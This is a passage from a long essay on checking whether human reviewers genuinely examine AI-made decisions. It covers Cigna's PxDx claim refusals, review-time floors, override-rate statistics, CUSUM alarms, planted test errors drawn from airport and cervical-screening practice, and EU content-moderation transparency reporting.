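A manager who controls the whole log could change an entry and recompute all the later hashes. If the insurer sends the latest hash to its regulator every evening, the regulator can inspect the log a year later and check that the entries recorded by a given evening haven't changed. The hash is about 64 characters long and contains no customer data. Numbering claims consecutively as they arrive also makes missing ones noticeable.

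American brokerage firms have worked under comparable rules for decades. In 1997 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began letting them keep required records electronically, provided that nobody could overwrite or erase the files. In 2022 it also allowed ordinary storage, provided that an audit trail preserves every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, so that an examiner can reconstruct the original. A senior executive or an outside party must also undertake to give regulators the records if the firm fails to. That last requirement is probably the most useful one to copy, because regulators can't use even perfectly preserved records without access to them.

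The brokers' experience also shows that protected storage protects only the records that reach it. In September 2022 the SEC and another regulator announced penalties of about $1.8 billion against a group of Wall Street firms whose employees had discussed business on personal messaging apps. Those messages never entered the archive. An insurer's clerks could similarly settle difficult claims in a chat window and type the agreed decision into the log afterwards.

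Hospital record systems offer a model for the "evidence viewed" field. They automatically log who opened which patient's file and when, mainly to catch staff who snoop. In 2008 UCLA Medical Center disciplined more than a dozen employees for looking at Britney Spears's records without a medical reason. An insurer could use the same kind of log to find people who decided a claim without opening a file they needed to see.

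Estonia goes further and lets patients look up who has viewed their health data. An insurer could similarly show customers when a member of staff opened their claim and when it was refused, which would reveal refusals made within a minute of opening. One customer can't calculate review coverage from a single claim, but a few hundred customers comparing entries could get a fair idea of how their insurer handles claims.

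### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on records from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. The records showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused to pay more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

The claims came from a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"). It compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis and flags pairs that aren't on Cigna's list. Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors, then signed the refusals in batches, according to former employees. One of those doctors told ProPublica that signing fifty took ten seconds.

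Refusing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours of doctors' time at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 30,000 hours at six minutes each, or about 90 doctors working full time for the two months. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in that period, and three directors together accounted for more than 260,000.

Managers had easy access to these figures. Every month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. Patients got a letter signed by a doctor. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, received one refusing to pay for a $350 vitamin D test, and only its vague wording made him suspect that the signer had taken little care. He appealed twice. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer concluded that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

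ProPublica also obtained the equivalent of a change-log entry. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Until then it had paid every claim for the test without review. Officials estimated that adding the test would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added it.

That is a saving of about $135 per refusal. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, can cost a few hundred dollars. Ordinary review would have cost more than it saved, so the refusals saved money only if the doctors spent almost no time on them. Anyone who saw the estimate and knew that a doctor's review had been promised could have worked this out nine years before the public heard of PxDx.

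#### Cigna's reply

Cigna disputes this account. Its statement responding to the coverage described PxDx as software that speeds up payment, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm" (Cigna, 2023). The software runs after patients have been treated, and doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill them for what it refuses. Cigna's fact sheet, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, adds that the system covers about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Cigna maintains that medical directors review the rest and that a doctor who entered the wrong diagnosis code can resubmit the claim.

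Some of this is a good defence of the software. If more than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test and the doctor supplied none of them, a second doctor may have little to add. But then Cigna would be more honest to tell customers that software checks the codes. The 94% figure is also no defence against the complaint, which isn't about Cigna paying claims too quickly.

In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Whether PxDx counts as an algorithm matters little, because human review has to catch many of the same problems with a simple matching rule as with a language model.

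The main dispute is about what the doctors did. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in which each side summarised its case, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no alternative. They wrote that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that PxDx cases were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse". A log of when each claim was opened and closed would settle most of this dispute.

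#### Where the case stands

Customers sued Cigna in California in July 2023, four months after the article, alleging that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors operated the system. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading and let part of the case go ahead. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that a plan promising decisions by a medical director does not let an algorithm decide while the doctor merely "pushes the button". A judge assumes at that stage that the customers' allegations are true, so Drozd interpreted the promise without deciding whether Cigna broke it.

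The same order shows how little the customers knew about PxDx. Three of the six could not pursue their complaints about it because a Cigna medical officer declared that the company's records contained no PxDx letters for their claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary. A fourth, Randall Rentsch, said that he had received a letter mentioning PxDx in 2016, which Cigna denies sending, but that he learned what Cigna was doing with PxDx only from ProPublica. Drozd dismissed two of Rentsch's three claims as out of time, partly because he treated the letter as notice, although the name of an internal process tells a customer almost nothing.

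By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and lawyers had questioned about eight witnesses, in work shared with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes that the customers ask on 29 October for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and that the two sides finish arguing that request in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. No court has yet decided how Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims.

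Officials outside Cigna knew little more than its customers did. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that the system raised "some red flags", but it was responding to a reporter's description. When Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna for answers, she had to infer from a different kind of refusal, made before treatment and later overturned, and she qualified the inference with "if these figures are at all illustrative", ProPublica reported. Cigna had introduced the system more than a decade before the article, and it counted the refusals in its own spreadsheets throughout the two months in question.

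### What review times can prove

A very short review time is strong evidence that the clerk didn't read the file, because nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but a long one is only weak evidence that they did, because they may have been away from their desk.

An insurer can use this asymmetry by estimating a floor, the shortest time a competent person would need to examine a given kind of claim. It might time its best clerks as they review fifty claims as fast as they responsibly can. The floor may be only a few seconds for a short, plain-language description like those in Yan's experiment, but it would be several minutes for a disputed hospital bill.

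The share of reviews shorter than the minimum time a real review could take is more informative than the average review time. If a clerk spends six minutes on half of the claims and five seconds on the other half, the average is about three minutes, which looks respectable even though the clerk has examined only half of the claims.

Once clerks know about the minimum review time, some will leave files open to look busy. If the insurer flags everything under two minutes, it should expect a lot of reviews lasting two minutes and ten seconds. This padding is often visible because real reviews vary in length and generally take longer for longer files. A clerk who spends the same time on a two-page claim as on a forty-page one probably isn't reading either one. A clerk may also open ten claims at once, wait six minutes and approve them all. The review times then add up to an hour, but the opening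 and closing times overlap and show that only six minutes passed.

Recording which documents the clerk opened makes padding review times more laborious, because the clerk has to click through the invoice and the doctor's notes. Someone determined to avoid the work can still do that without reading them. But rubber-stamping is attractive mainly because it saves time, and a clerk who must open every document and keep each file open for a plausible period saves little. Such clerks may well end up doing the review.

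### Why the override rate has two explanations

The override rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. A sudden fall in this rate can mean either that reviewers have started rubber-stamping or that the AI system has improved.

Let e be the AI system's error rate among reviewed cases and d the reviewers' catch rate. If reviewers never change a correct decision, the override rate r is

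r = e × d

One equation cannot determine two unknowns. Suppose the override rate falls from 4% to 1%. For every 10,000 reviewed claims, any of these could have happened:

| Situation | AI error rate (e) | Catch rate (d) | Override rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 5% | 80% | 4% | 100 |
| The AI system improved | 1.25% | 80% | 1% | 25 |
| Both changed | 2.5% | 40% | 1% | 150 |
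| The reviewers stopped looking | 5% | 20% | 1% | 400 |

The last row has sixteen times as many missed errors as the second, but the same override rate. A manager will naturally prefer to explain that rate by assuming the company bought a good system.

A steady override rate can also be misleading. If the AI system's error rate doubles to 10% while the share of errors that reviewers catch halves to 40%, the override rate stays at 4% but missed errors rise from 100 to 600 per 10,000 decisions. This is plausible because participants in the heart-sound trial grew less accurate as their AI aid got worse.

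Reviewers sometimes change correct decisions. If they change a share f of them, the formula becomes r = e × d + (1 − e) × f. The extra term makes the rate easy to fake, so an override target is worse than no target. A clerk who must override 4% of claims could pick them at random. Out of 10,000 claims with 500 errors, that clerk would change 400, the same number as a careful colleague, but on average would correct only 20 errors and change 380 correct decisions.

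Other fields in the log can help explain a fall in overrides. If overrides fall for every clerk on the day after a software update, the update is the likely cause. A gradual fall alongside shorter review times probably comes from a change in how the clerks review cases.

Comparing clerks helps more, as long as the insurer assigns claims at random. All clerks then face about the same error rate, so e cancels out and the ratio of two clerks' override rates equals the ratio of their catch rates. If Anna overrides 40 of 1,000 claims and Ben overrides 10 of 1,000, Ben is catching about a quarter as many errors as Anna, unless she is changing a lot of correct decisions. The same reasoning works for one clerk at different times of day. The AI system makes mistakes at the same rate in the morning and the afternoon, so a clerk whose override rate falls from 4% to 2% between the two is probably getting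 tired.

These comparisons give only relative catch rates. If Anna and Ben have both stopped reading, their override rates will match and nothing will look wrong. To find out what share of errors each of them catches, the insurer has to give them cases with known errors.

### An alarm for falling overrides

A fall in overrides is ambiguous but still worth noticing quickly. Weekly counts vary, so a manager who reacts to every low week will waste a lot of time, but waiting for an unmistakable drop may take months. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a method that handles this well, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. It adds up shortfalls from week to week, so that several slightly low weeks count as much as one very low one.

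Suppose the insurer's clerks normally override 40 claims a week, and the insurer wants to detect a drop to about 25. It picks a reference value roughly halfway between, say 32. Each week it subtracts the actual count from 32 and adds the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, the insurer sets it to zero, so that weeks with many overrides don't offset later weeks with few. The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold, here 20.

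In a normal week, 32 − 40 = −8, and the total stays at zero. If overrides fall to 25, each week adds 7:

| Week after the fall | Overrides | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 25 | 7 | 14 |
| 3 | 25 | 7 | 21 (alarm) |

Actual counts would vary around 25, but the average delay would still be between three and four weeks. If the normal counts varied only by chance, a false alarm would occur less than once in a century. The chart has a bigger advantage when the fall is smaller. If overrides drop to 30, the chart takes about ten weeks on average to detect the change, whereas a rule that waits for a single week with 21 or fewer overrides takes about eighteen.

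Most false alarms would come from ordinary events. In two quiet weeks around Christmas, the clerks might review half as many claims as usual and override 20 each week. This would add 24 to the total and set off the alarm, even though the clerks were as careful as before. The insurer can avoid this by adjusting the reference value to the number of claims reviewed. But it should chart that number too, because a cut in the share of claims reviewed would lower expected and actual overrides together and leave no shortfall.

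#### Choosing the baseline

The figure of 40 is a baseline, and a badly chosen baseline can make the alarm useless. If the clerks were already rubber-stamping when the insurer started the chart, their poor performance becomes the standard. The best baseline comes from a period when someone independently measured the catch rate.

Updating the baseline too readily is also dangerous. Suppose the insurer recalculates it every quarter from recent weeks and keeps the reference value at 80% of it. If overrides fall by 5% a quarter, they never come near the reference value, and the alarm almost certainly never goes off. After two years, overrides have fallen from 40 a week to about 27. With a fixed baseline, the alarm would have gone off well before then. The insurer does sometimes have to change the baseline, for instance after a major software update, but whoever changes it should record the change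 in the change log with evidence that the AI system really improved.

A chart with a fixed baseline can still miss a fall that stops early. If the catch rate slips from 80% to 66%, overrides settle at 33 a week, just above the reference value, and the alarm may not go off for years. A higher reference value would detect this fall but also cause more false alarms.

The calculation can be done in a spreadsheet at no cost, but someone has to spend time investigating each alarm. That person should not be the manager whose budget improves if the investigation concludes that the AI got better.

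### Watching the people who review

A log of when each clerk opened each file, what they read and how long they took also records their working day in detail. Clerks may reasonably resent this, and privacy and employment law limits such monitoring in many countries. Monitoring can also defeat its own purpose. Cigna's scorecards tracked its doctors' speed, and doctors who know they are being timed have a reason to go faster.

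An insurer can make monitoring less intrusive without losing much evidence. It needs to record only what happens inside the review software, not keystrokes, webcam images or toilet breaks. It can delete names after a few months and keep the figures. It can also bar managers from using review times to set pay or discipline staff, which would remove much of the incentive to leave files open to make reviews look longer.

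Reporting only team averages, a common compromise, hides too much. At Cigna, three doctors signed most of the refusals, which a departmental average would have hidden. It seems better to keep individual figures for an auditor to see and show line managers only the team's.

These records can also protect clerks. When careless review comes to light, an organisation will be tempted to blame whoever clicked "approve". If the log shows that a clerk received 400 claims a day, and that proper review of each takes six minutes, the clerk would have needed 40 hours a day to do the job, so the person who set the quota is more accountable than the clerk.

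## Testing reviewers with planted errors and second readings

When overrides at the imaginary insurer fall from 4% to 1%, the insurer can't tell from its logs whether the AI system has improved or the clerks have stopped looking. It can test this with planted errors, which are cases known to be wrong that are added to the review queue to see whether reviewers catch them. If clerks still catch 80% of the planted errors, the AI system has probably improved. If they catch 20%, the system is probably still getting about 5% of claims wrong, because the override rate divided by the catch rate gives the error rate.

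### How to plant an error

The best errors to plant are ones the AI system has actually made. For example, an insurer can take an old claim that the system wrongly refused, change the name, dates and amounts, and send it to a clerk as a new claim with the system's original reasons for refusing. Those reasons often make a wrong decision convincing, and invented errors usually lack them.

Planted errors should vary in difficulty and be about as rare as real ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI systems that review scientific papers, has a design worth copying. It grades each planted error as subtle, clear or blatant, and spreads the errors for each paper over three copies so that no copy contains implausibly many. It measures false alarms with a fourth copy that has no planted errors. The insurer needs clean cases too, because a clerk who objects to every claim would catch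 every planted error.

Some of the planted errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak had created the seven errors that every system missed by deleting information. Human reviewers may well have the same weakness, since a missing invoice is harder to notice than a wrong figure.

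The clerks should know that the insurer plants errors, but not when. Their verdicts on planted claims should have no real effect, so the payment system needs a list of those claims and has to discard the verdicts. The insurer must also leave these claims out of its ordinary statistics, or they will inflate the override rate.

When a clerk misses a planted error, the insurer should show them what they missed. If the whole team's catch rate has dropped, the clerks have presumably missed real errors too, and someone should re-examine the claims they recently approved.

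Planting errors in the review queue measures only the catch rate. If the insurer plants them earlier, before the selection rule decides which claims go to staff, the test measures the effective catch rate (c × d). With 20% coverage and an 80% catch rate, clerks would correct about 16 of 100 errors planted this way. If a manager then halved the sampling rate, the number corrected would fall to about eight. Neither version shows whether a person caught the errors, because a clerk who pastes every file into a good chatbot may also get an excellent score.

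### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have tested their security staff this way for more than twenty years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener checks the bag again without the fake item, in case the bag also contains a real one.

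The largest study of what these scores measure comes from a European airport. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners saw over four years. The target was to project an item onto 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners' scores on the projected images predicted their results in the covert tests, so the scores reflect a real ability to find threats. Earlier evidence was less clear, as a study by other researchers had found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another.

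Comparing individual screeners takes a lot of images. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true differences between people, as opposed to chance. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener give a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. For decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. A standard formula, which fitted their data, predicts the reliability of a test k times as long:

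new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a test with 100 images has a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 would take about 171 images and reaching 0.9 about 386. The test also has to be hard enough, because if nearly everyone finds more than 90% of the items, the remaining differences between their scores are mostly luck.

There is less evidence that projection makes people better screeners. It should help, because it makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. But projected threats appear in only about 3% of bags, so threats are still rare enough for the low-prevalence effect to matter. An insurer should probably value planted errors mainly as a way to measure reviewers, with any improvement in alertness as a secondary benefit.

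### How many planted errors are enough

A few planted errors can reveal a collapse in the catch rate, but a modest decline takes many more. Suppose clerks normally catch a share p₀ of planted errors, and the insurer wants to detect a fall to p₁. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. A common approximation for the number of planted errors it needs is

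n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The constants come from the normal distribution, 1.645 for the 5% risk and 0.842 for the 80% chance.

| Catch rate falls from 80% to | Planted errors needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 419 |
| 70% | 109 |
| 60% | 29 |
| 50% | 13 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many planted errors.

The approximation is rough for small numbers. With 13 planted errors, an alarm at five or more misses would detect a fall to 50% about 87% of the time, but would also go off about 10% of the time when nothing had changed. Raising the threshold to six cuts false alarms to 3% but also lowers detection to 71%. By an exact calculation, the insurer needs 17 planted errors to meet both targets.

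If the insurer's clerks review 20,000 claims a year and it adds one planted error per 100 claims, it gets 200 results a year. It would have 13 results in three and a half weeks and 109 in about six and a half months, which is much faster than waiting for lawsuits. But with ten clerks, each sees only 20 planted errors a year, and collecting 109 results for one clerk would take more than five years. The insurer can watch for small declines across the team, but can detect only large ones in an individual clerk.

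It should also be slow to punish anyone, because if 30 careful clerks each face 13 planted errors, about one of them will miss six or more by chance.

#### Small deployments

Planted errors are harder to use in a clinic whose physicians review only 50 AI-proposed prescriptions a month. One planted error a month would make up about 2% of their cases. At that rate, collecting 13 results would take 13 months and collecting 109 would take about nine years, both longer than the initial 12-month term of Utah's agreement with Doctronic.

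Planting all 13 in one month would be faster, but a fifth of the cases would then be wrong and the physicians would soon notice. They would also do better than usual, as the radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues did when cancer was common.

The clinic could instead look only for a collapse. With five planted errors and an alarm at three misses, it would detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 20% about 94% of the time, with a 6% risk of a false alarm. Clinics could also pool their results. Ten clinics that each planted one error a month would collect 13 results in about six weeks. The pooled results would show whether physicians were becoming less careful overall, but not at which clinic. A small organisation that can do neither has little basis for claiming that its reviewers still catch most errors.

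### What can go wrong with planted errors

#### Reviewers learn to recognise them

Clerks may recognise a planted claim because its number is out of sequence, the customer has no earlier history, or a colleague has already seen it. They can then score well on the test while approving every other claim unread.

This seems to have happened in American airport security, with human testers instead of images. Local staff of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) arrange covert tests at checkpoints. In 2015 TSA hired a contractor to run the same tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than on the local tests, according to *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). TSA officials suspected the local tests had not stayed secret. Seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding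 testers the screeners wouldn't know.

An insurer can make planted claims harder to recognise by giving them ordinary numbers and histories and by retiring them regularly. The airport in the study by Buser and colleagues had about 1,000 images for each type of machine and replaced at least a tenth of them every year. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* likewise advises organisations to keep test cases secret and rotate them. If clerks still recognise planted claims, they should catch a larger share of planted errors than of real ones, and a second reading can measure the difference.

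#### Unrealistic errors flatter or punish

Reviewers may find a planted error too easily because it looks fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to judge 600 projected images. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic. In some, the item seemed to pass through another object. Others showed something no terrorist would do, such as putting a gun on top of a small purse.

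Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the scores probably overstate how well screeners find real threats but are still useful for comparing screeners. The same is probably true of clerks' scores. A catch rate of 80% on planted claims may mean 60% on real ones, but a fall to 50% on similar planted claims would still suggest that review had worsened.

Screeners found 65% of the images projected into trays of loose items unrealistic, compared with 8% of those projected into bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting more items into bags but keeping some in trays so that screeners still look there. Insurers face a similar choice between planting errors where they look natural and planting them everywhere clerks should look.

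Planted errors can also be unfair to reviewers if the answer key is wrong. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a check of 40 errors planted in scientific papers. Of these, 33 were definitely errors, five were ambiguous, and two weren't errors. If an insurer's planted claims were equally flawed, a clerk who caught 80% of the genuine errors and rightly approved the claims that weren't clearly wrong would score 66%. Before planting a claim, the insurer should have two experienced people judge it independently, and drop it if they disagree. It should also recheck any claim that nearly everyone misses. The TSA does this with its planted images, and replaces those that almost everyone finds.

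#### A test could do real damage

If a reviewer approves a dangerous prescription planted as a test, the pharmacy must not dispense it. In airport tests, the fake bomb exists only on the screen. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the dangerous command didn't run even if the tester approved it. Clinics and insurers have to build the same protection into systems designed to act on approvals.

The safest approach is to use invented patients and customers, so that no patient can take the medicine if the block on a planted prescription fails. The clinic should never insert a wrong dose into a real patient's file, however briefly, because another doctor might open it. The clinic can first try the block on a few harmless cases, such as correct renewals for invented patients. If the block doesn't reliably stop those, the clinic should test its physicians on a copy of the system instead. The physicians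 will then know that they are being tested, so the result will show their best performance rather than their usual one.

The tests also take time away from real cases. For the insurer, 200 planted claims at six minutes each take 20 hours of clerks' time a year, compared with 2,000 hours of ordinary review. Preparing the claims may take longer, but the insurer can reduce that time by giving each claim to all ten clerks at different times. It then needs only 20 claims to get 200 results, which adds 20 hours of preparation if each claim takes an hour, though a clerk who recognises a planted claim may warn the others.

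### Second readings and the cervical smear

People can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Finding other kinds requires a second reading, in which another person reviews a real case without knowing the first reviewer's verdict.

American laboratories have decades of experience with a similar problem. A technician examines cells from a cervical smear under a microscope for signs of cancer. If the technician sees nothing wrong, the woman gets a negative result and usually nobody looks at the slide again. A missed abnormality may go unnoticed for years, much like a wrong AI decision that a clerk has approved.

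In 1987 Walt Bogdanich of The Wall Street Journal reported that some high-volume laboratories paid technicians by the slide and let them rush through far too many. Women whose slides showed visible signs of cancer had received negative results. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, which led to national limits on technicians' workloads and a requirement to recheck some negative slides.

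#### What the rules require now

The current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, limits a technician to 100 slides in 24 hours. The work must be spread over at least eight hours, which allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide at the maximum. The limit covers all the laboratories where the person works, and the laboratory must not treat it as a target. A supervisor sets a personal limit for each technician based on performance and reassesses it at least every six months.

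Laboratories must also recheck at least 10% of the cases that technicians call negative. They choose some at random and some from patients with a higher risk of cervical cancer, and must finish rechecking before they report the results. If a patient turns out to have cancer or a serious precancerous change, the laboratory must recheck all her available negative slides from the previous five years.

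The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, has proposed standards with a lower maximum of 80 gynecologic slides a day, or six minutes each.

The federal regulation covers automated screening only briefly, requiring laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions and the other applicable rules. Some devices select parts of a slide for the technician to examine, and their instructions can allow more than 100 slides a day. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, a slide counts as half if the technician looks only at the selected parts and finds nothing abnormal, and as one and a half if the technician then has to examine all of it. A technician could therefore read up to 200 partly viewed slides a day, at 2.4 minutes each.

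So a laboratory that buys such a device can halve the time a person spends on most slides without breaking the rule. This may be worthwhile if the device selects the right places, but the technician never sees abnormalities elsewhere on the slide. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, told a federal advisory meeting that almost any reduction in the limits would be an improvement, but that changing the numbers alone wouldn't be enough. An insurer should set its own time limits for AI-assisted reviews and check them with planted errors, instead of accepting a software supplier's figure.

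#### How many missed cases rescreening finds

Rechecking 10% of negative slides finds few of the missed abnormalities. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) cites a trial in which people rechecking slides caught only 30% of the missed abnormalities when the mildest category was counted, and none when only more serious categories were. Most American laboratories used rechecking to calculate that their technicians caught well over 95% of abnormalities, but large blinded studies found that technicians caught about 80%.

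For example, suppose 200 of 10,000 slides are abnormal and technicians catch 160 of them, or 80%. The laboratory rechecks a random tenth of the slides they marked negative, which should include about four of the 40 they missed. If the second person catches 30% of those, they find about 1.2. The laboratory multiplies by ten, concludes that its technicians missed 12 abnormal slides, and reports a catch rate of 93% (160 out of 172). If the second person caught even fewer, the reported rate would be higher still.

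The laboratory can divide the 12 by 0.3 to get the correct figure of 40 only if it knows that the second person catches 30%. It can't learn that by rechecking negative slides. The second person also knows that someone has already called every slide negative, so the recheck isn't a true second reading. They have good reason to expect nothing, and the low-prevalence effect probably makes them miss more.

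Renshaw and colleagues describe a better method, which laboratories in Canada and Britain have used. Someone takes a quick look at every slide before the full examination, and the technician who does the full examination doesn't know the result. The laboratory can then judge the quick look by the abnormal slides that the full examination finds. At McGill University's hospital laboratory, staff did this for 51,792 slides, and most of the quick looks took 45 to 90 seconds. After correcting for what the quick look missed, they estimated that the laboratory caught 85% of abnormalities in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight. Individual technicians ranged from 64% to 100%.

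The McGill data also suggest that the override rate, or how often reviewers object, can identify very poor reviewers but is much less useful for ranking good ones. In the first period, technicians who called more slides abnormal also tended to catch more of the true abnormalities, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation fell to 0.28 in the second period and was about zero among a group selected for an average catch rate of 95%. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 11 to 15 technicians.

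#### Second readings at the insurer

The insurer could copy this by having a second person read 1,000 random claims before the clerks do. If this person finds 16 errors and the clerks then catch 12 of them, the clerks' catch rate is about 75%. Nobody needs to know in advance which claims are wrong, though an expert has to settle the disagreements. The estimate will be too high if the clerks and the second reader tend to miss the same errors, and 16 is a small sample. The second reading would take 100 hours, while the clerks could review 16 planted errors in less than two.

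Planted errors take much less work for routine monitoring, while second readings can show whether the planted errors resemble real ones. If clerks miss 50% of the AI system's real errors but only 20% of the planted ones, the planted ones may be too easy, or the clerks may share the system's blind spots or defer to its reasoning. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses the ratio of the first miss rate to the second to measure whether reviewers fail independently of the AI system, provided the planted errors didn't come from that system. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, while a higher one, such as the 2.5 here, indicates that reviewers are especially likely to miss the errors the system makes.

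The insurer can also plant errors among the claims that the second readers see. *Technological advances*, a review of cervical screening in Wales, describes a similar practice. Welsh laboratories took a rapid second look at every slide that technicians had called normal, and at least two laboratories added known abnormal slides to check that the method worked. Experts had recommended a 60-second look at every slide over a full recheck of 10% of slides because it was just as good at preventing missed cases.

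Rechecking earlier readings in cases that ended in harm finds more errors per case, but finds them late. *Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives* reports a double-blind review of negative smears from women in Spain who were later diagnosed with cervical cancer. The reviewers classed 27.1% as false negatives. Such a review can expose a careless laboratory and protect its other patients, but it comes too late to give the women whose cancer prompted it an earlier diagnosis.

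### When the organisation stops testing or ignores the results

A manager who dislikes the results can end the tests, as U.S. Bancorp did with its checks of transactions just outside its alert limits. Tests can also lapse for technical reasons. When some American airports got new X-ray machines, the TSA turned off threat image projection on them for an extended period because the software was incompatible. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no projection results. TSA policy required monthly reports, but the agency had no process for checking whether every airport had sent them.

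An organisation can't entirely prevent someone from quietly stopping these tests, but it can make a halt easy to notice. The insurer could promise its regulator at least 50 planted errors every quarter and report how many were planted and how many were caught. A quarter with no report would then be a warning. Turning the tests off should also require an entry in the change log, with a reason and a date for restarting them. A laboratory that quietly stops rechecking smear slides breaks federal rules and leaves a gap in its required records.

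Making managers act on the results is harder. Starting in 2015, the TSA's Inspection office submitted nine security vulnerabilities it had found through covert tests. By September 2018, the agency's formal process had resolved none, Defense Daily reported. The insurer could agree on the consequences before testing, when nobody knows whose results will be bad. For instance, if the catch rate falls below 60%, the insurer would halve the number of claims each clerk reviews in a day and restore fuller review of the AI system's decisions.

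### Who should hold the answer key

The answer key lists the planted cases and their correct verdicts. The reviewers' manager shouldn't hold it, because a good score makes the manager look good and the manager could get one by quietly warning the reviewers. The team that built or bought the AI system shouldn't hold it either, since it may want to show that the reviewers are unnecessary.

The TSA's experience supports keeping the answer key from the people who manage the reviewers. In 2019 GAO examined the two TSA offices that ran covert tests. Inspection's results were of good quality, according to Defense Daily, but Security Operations, which manages the screeners, couldn't ensure the quality of its own.

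Hiring an outsider isn't always enough, because a contractor who hopes for another contract may also be lenient. The TSA once paid a contractor to grade its screeners' annual skills test. Pass rates dropped when the agency's own staff took over the grading in 2010, and officials said this was because the new graders were less flexible.

The insurer would probably do best to split the work. Internal auditors from outside the claims department could write the errors, since they know enough about claims to make them convincing. The regulator, or an auditor it appoints, should approve the errors, hold the key and receive the scores directly. In a partial precedent from aviation, Britain's Department for Transport (2025) lists the library of threat images approved for the country's screening equipment.

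If the regulator doesn't have the staff for this, the insurer can keep the answer key and send the regulator a hash of it before each round of tests. The insurer could still warn its clerks, but it couldn't later drop the errors they missed or change the right answers without the regulator noticing.

Reviewers' scores can often be made public even though the planted cases must stay secret. The TSA keeps its screeners' results confidential because they could help an attacker. An insurer could make the same argument about how often its clerks wrongly approve fraudulent claims, but not about how often they catch wrongful refusals, because knowing that wouldn't help a criminal.

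## What public reporting reveals: the EU's record of content moderation decisions

An insurer's logs and test scores help its customers only if somebody publishes them. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, makes some publication compulsory for content moderation. Platforms must declare how far software was involved in each restriction, and the largest must also publish how many moderators they have. Content moderation should therefore be where public reporting is most likely to reveal a quiet withdrawal of human review.

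### Two channels

When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons. It also sends a copy, without personal data, to the Transparency Database. The European Commission has run the database since 25 September 2023, and anyone can search and download it. In each entry, the platform states in one field whether software detected the content, and in another whether the decision was not automated, partially automated or fully automated.

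The second channel is the transparency report, which covers a whole period instead of one decision. Most providers publish one a year. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU publish one every six months and must include details of their moderation teams and the languages they work in, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Reports also include the error rates of automated systems.

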